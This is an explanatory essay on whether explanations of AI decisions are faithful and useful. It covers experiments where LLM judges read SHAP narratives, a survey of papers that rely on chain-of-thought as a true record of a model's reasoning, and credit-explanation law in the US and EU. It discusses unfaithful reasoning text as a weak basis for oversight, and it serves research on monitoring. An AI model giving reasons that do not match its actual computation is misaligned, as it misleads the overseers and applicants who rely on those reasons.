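In one task, the judge estimated how far off a forecast was by choosing one of four ranges, from under 5 per cent to 30 per cent or more. The researchers ran this task twice, and the second time they also gave some judges a narrative written for a different week. In another task, the judge predicted whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same after the three most influential inputs changed. To test learning, the researchers showed the judge five earlier weeks, with or without narratives, and then a new week without a narrative.

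The judges' last task was to classify forecasts as reliable or unreliable. They saw forecasts made from each week's real inputs and from a corrupted version, in which the researchers had made past use unusually low in the cold season and unusually high in the warm season. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments. Both groups of judges had the SHAP values in every row.

| Task | Without narrative | With narrative |
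|---|---|---|
| Estimate the forecast's error | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| Estimate the error, second experiment | 45.0 | 47.9 (45.8 with another week's narrative) |
| Predict the effect of changed inputs | 53.3 | 57.9 |
| Estimate the error after five examples | 36.4 | 40.5 |
| Recognise a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0 | 98.3 |
| Recognise a corrupted forecast as unreliable | 30.0 | 15.0 |

None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that good narratives do not improve accuracy, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. The true error fell in the same range, 5 to 15 per cent, in 29 of the 60 weeks. A judge who always chose that range would have been right 48.3 per cent of the time, more often than any group in the first two rows. A task that the judges could not do can hardly test whether narratives help. In the first two rows,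 the two groups without narratives had the same information as each other but scored 41.7 and 45.0 per cent, a bigger gap than any that the narratives produced. For the changed inputs, the results are compatible with narratives doing anything from slightly lowering the odds of a correct answer to more than doubling them.

The judges also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In the second experiment, the average was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with one written for another week. The rise was significant for the right narrative and just missed significance for the wrong one (p = 0.051). The two narratives did not differ significantly. Lukassen and colleagues infer that text raises confidence, whatever its content. This is reasonable, but the rises are small, and in the first experiment adding a narrative to the SHAP values and accuracy figures did not significantly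 change confidence.

The result for corrupted forecasts is stronger and more worrying. With a narrative, the judges detected half as many of them, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The narratives seem to have made judges more likely to answer "reliable" in general, which helped slightly with normal forecasts and hurt with corrupted ones. Average accuracy across the two kinds of forecast fell from 62.5 to 56.7 per cent. One flaw is that the researchers counted every uncorrupted forecast as reliable, although some of these had errors of up to 80 per cent.

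According to Lukassen and colleagues, the narratives described the SHAP values faithfully, and the SHAP values described how the model had responded to the corrupted inputs. An accurate explanation of why a model made a bad forecast can still make the forecast look sensible. Lukassen and colleagues suggest displaying a separate warning, preferably before the narrative, when an input is unlike the training data. A bank could do the same for an applicant whose record is unlike most of those in the training data.

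No people took part in these experiments, and all the data came from one household. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are well behind the best models of late 2026, and each sometimes judged its own narratives. Lukassen and colleagues think the gap between quality and usefulness may be larger for people, because fluent prose sways them more easily. The gap could also be smaller, because language models can read a table of SHAP values. Developers write narratives for readers who can't use one, and the experiments leave out those readers, who have the most to gain.

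Most of the human studies that Lukassen and colleagues cite had similar results, though they tested charts and highlighted features more than prose. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people accept more of an AI system's wrong recommendations without improving how well the person and system performed together. Jesus and colleagues (2021) found that people decided less accurately with LIME or SHAP output than with the raw data alone. In work by Shymanski and colleagues (2025), users were as satisfied with explanations that contained no real information as with ones they could act on. Spillner and colleagues (2026) found that the trust people report can differ from how much they rely on a system, so a satisfaction survey is a poor substitute for a trial.

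Explanations have helped people in other ways. Van den Bulck and colleagues cite work by Martens and colleagues in which both lay users and experts found narratives much easier to understand than the SHAP output behind them. Hong and Roth's study suggests that self-explanations can also help people predict what a model will do. Neither finding shows that a loan officer will catch more of the network's mistakes. Changing how officers use the explanation may help more with that. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people relied less on wrong advice when the design forced them to think about the case themselves. A bank could, for example, have the officer record a decision before the network's recommendation appears.

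### How often researchers rely on the text

Barez and colleagues tried to measure how often research papers treat a chain of thought as a true account of a model's computation. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that were at least eight pages long and mentioned chain-of-thought reasoning in their abstracts. GPT-4o then sorted the papers into five levels:

- no claim that the reasoning makes the model interpretable
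- a claim that serves only as framing, such as an adjective in the abstract
- reasoning presented to people as an explanation, with nothing else depending on it
- a method that depends on the reasoning being a true account, such as diagnosing a model's errors by reading it
- a safety or deployment argument that depends on it

The last two levels contained 18.6 and 3.1 per cent of the papers, 21.7 per cent in total. Another 15.2 per cent presented the reasoning as an explanation without building on it. Reliance was more common in fields where mistakes are dangerous. It appeared in 14 of 35 medical papers and 14 of 37 on autonomous robots, compared with 3 of 13 in law and finance. Because there were only 35 medical papers, the underlying rate in medicine could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to over a half.

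The weak point is GPT-4o's sorting of the papers, which relied on up to 12,000 characters of excerpts from each. To check the labels, one of the researchers classified 100 randomly chosen papers without seeing GPT-4o's answers. The two agreed to within one level on 80 papers. GPT-4o put 10 papers in the top two levels that the researcher placed lower. If GPT-4o placed about 22 of the 100 papers in those levels, the same share as in the full set, the researcher confirmed only about 12. The true share could then be closer to one paper in eight, unless GPT-4o also missed some.

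GPT-4o's errors may not explain all of the disagreements. Most of the disputed papers used the reasoning inside a method, for instance to set rewards in training, without claiming that it made the model interpretable. The person put these papers at the lowest level, but GPT-4o's instructions list "rewarding or verifying individual reasoning steps" as an example of a method that depends on faithful reasoning. That dependence is doubtful, because rewarding correct steps may improve a model's answers even if the steps are a poor record of how it reached them.

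Barez and colleagues rechecked the papers in the three high-stakes fields, partly by hand, so those counts are probably more reliable than the overall figure. The levels record whether a paper relies on the text, not whether its authors tested the text first. Even at the lower estimate, more than 100 papers in the sample would have results or safety arguments that fail if the reasoning is unfaithful.

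### What the law requires

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the specific, principal reasons. A letter with only the words "does not meet our criteria" would not comply. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The payments-and-debt letter is specific, but if network A made the decision, the letter is false and does not comply. The bank would have to name the district. Lenders that report only the features with the highest SHAP values also take a risk, because a feature that settles the outcome can have a SHAP value of zero.

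The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes these rules, narrowed them in 2026. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, a law firm's summary, lists three main changes. The rule ends liability under the act for disparate impact (harm to a protected group from a policy that looks neutral), narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts credit programmes aimed at particular groups. None of these changes concerns the reasons a lender must give for a refusal. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal*, the rule was to take effect on 21 July. A bank whose network refuses everyone in a district where most people belong to one ethnic group may therefore face less liability than before, but it must still tell applicants that the district was the reason.

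Two Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) circulars, from 2022 and 2023, applied the duty to lenders that use complex algorithms. The CFPB withdrew a number of guidance documents in 2025, so a lender should confirm that these two are still in force before citing them. The duty itself comes from Regulation B and does not depend on the circulars.

European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means. The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified this requirement in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic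 data equal weight, and gave her a score that indicated very good credit. The Vienna court handling her case saw clear signs that this information was false.

The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". A narration, however sensible, does not meet that standard because it describes a procedure that the company may not have applied. The agency also could not comply by handing over a complex formula or a description of every step, since neither is concise and intelligible, so printing all of a network's weights would fail too. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says it may be appropriate to tell people how much the result would have changed with different data. A bank can produce that information with the same counterfactual edits it uses to test its letters.

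The Vienna court worried that a company could give wrong information without consequence if the person had no way to check it. An expert it appointed wanted the agency to disclose the formula, the value assigned to each item of the woman's data, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the explanation. But the Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming that trade secrets or other people's data are at stake must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A bank should therefore expect that somebody with access to its model may compare the letter with the decision.

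Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a further right. It applies when an organisation bases a significant decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, and the person affected considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide to the provision, notes that the duty falls on the organisation using the system, not its developer, and that the right applies even when a human takes part in the decision, a case the data protection rule does not cover. Article 86 does not include the words "actually applied", but an element that played no part in a decision cannot be one of its main elements, so an unfaithful reason should fail this requirement too.

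It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone or amend Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so the right appears to have applied since 2 August 2026.

However, the rules that define a high-risk system are among the postponed ones. The same regulation exempts high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Read literally, the exemption means that a private bank with a scoring model in service today would not have to explain its decisions under Article 86 unless it significantly changed the model's design after December 2027. A court might read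 the exemption more narrowly. Data protection law requires the bank to explain purely automated refusals in any case.

### A model statement

Barez and colleagues recommend that anyone who offers a chain of thought as an explanation also publish the results of faithfulness tests, though they leave open which tests to require. The same advice suits a separate explanation module. An auditor or a complaints officer could use a statement like the following, with invented figures, to judge how far to trust the bank's letters.

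> This statement covers refusal letters from explanation module 2.1 about decisions by credit model 4.2, and the bank will repeat the tests if it changes either one. In October 2026, the bank drew 500 refused applications at random, removed the causes named in each letter, corrected the fields that depend on them and ran the model again. The model approved 460 of the 500. The bank then restored the original applications and changed the district and the employer, one at a time. This reversed 12 refusals, and the letter had named the relevant field in 7 of them. In a copy of the model that the bank had trained to refuse everyone from one district, the letters named the district in 70 per cent of the affected refusals, compared with 10 per cent for an otherwise identical copy without that bias. The bank has not tested fields other than those named in the letters, the district and the employer.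 The sample included only four applications from people with income from abroad, too few to show whether letters to such applicants are reliable. The bank has not examined the model's internal activity or measured whether the letters help loan officers notice the model's mistakes. It repeats the edits for every refusal. If a letter fails, the bank withdraws the refusal and a loan officer decides the application without the model. Applicants may rely on a letter that passes when they contest a decision, but staff may not cite the letters as evidence that the model ignores the district or any other field.
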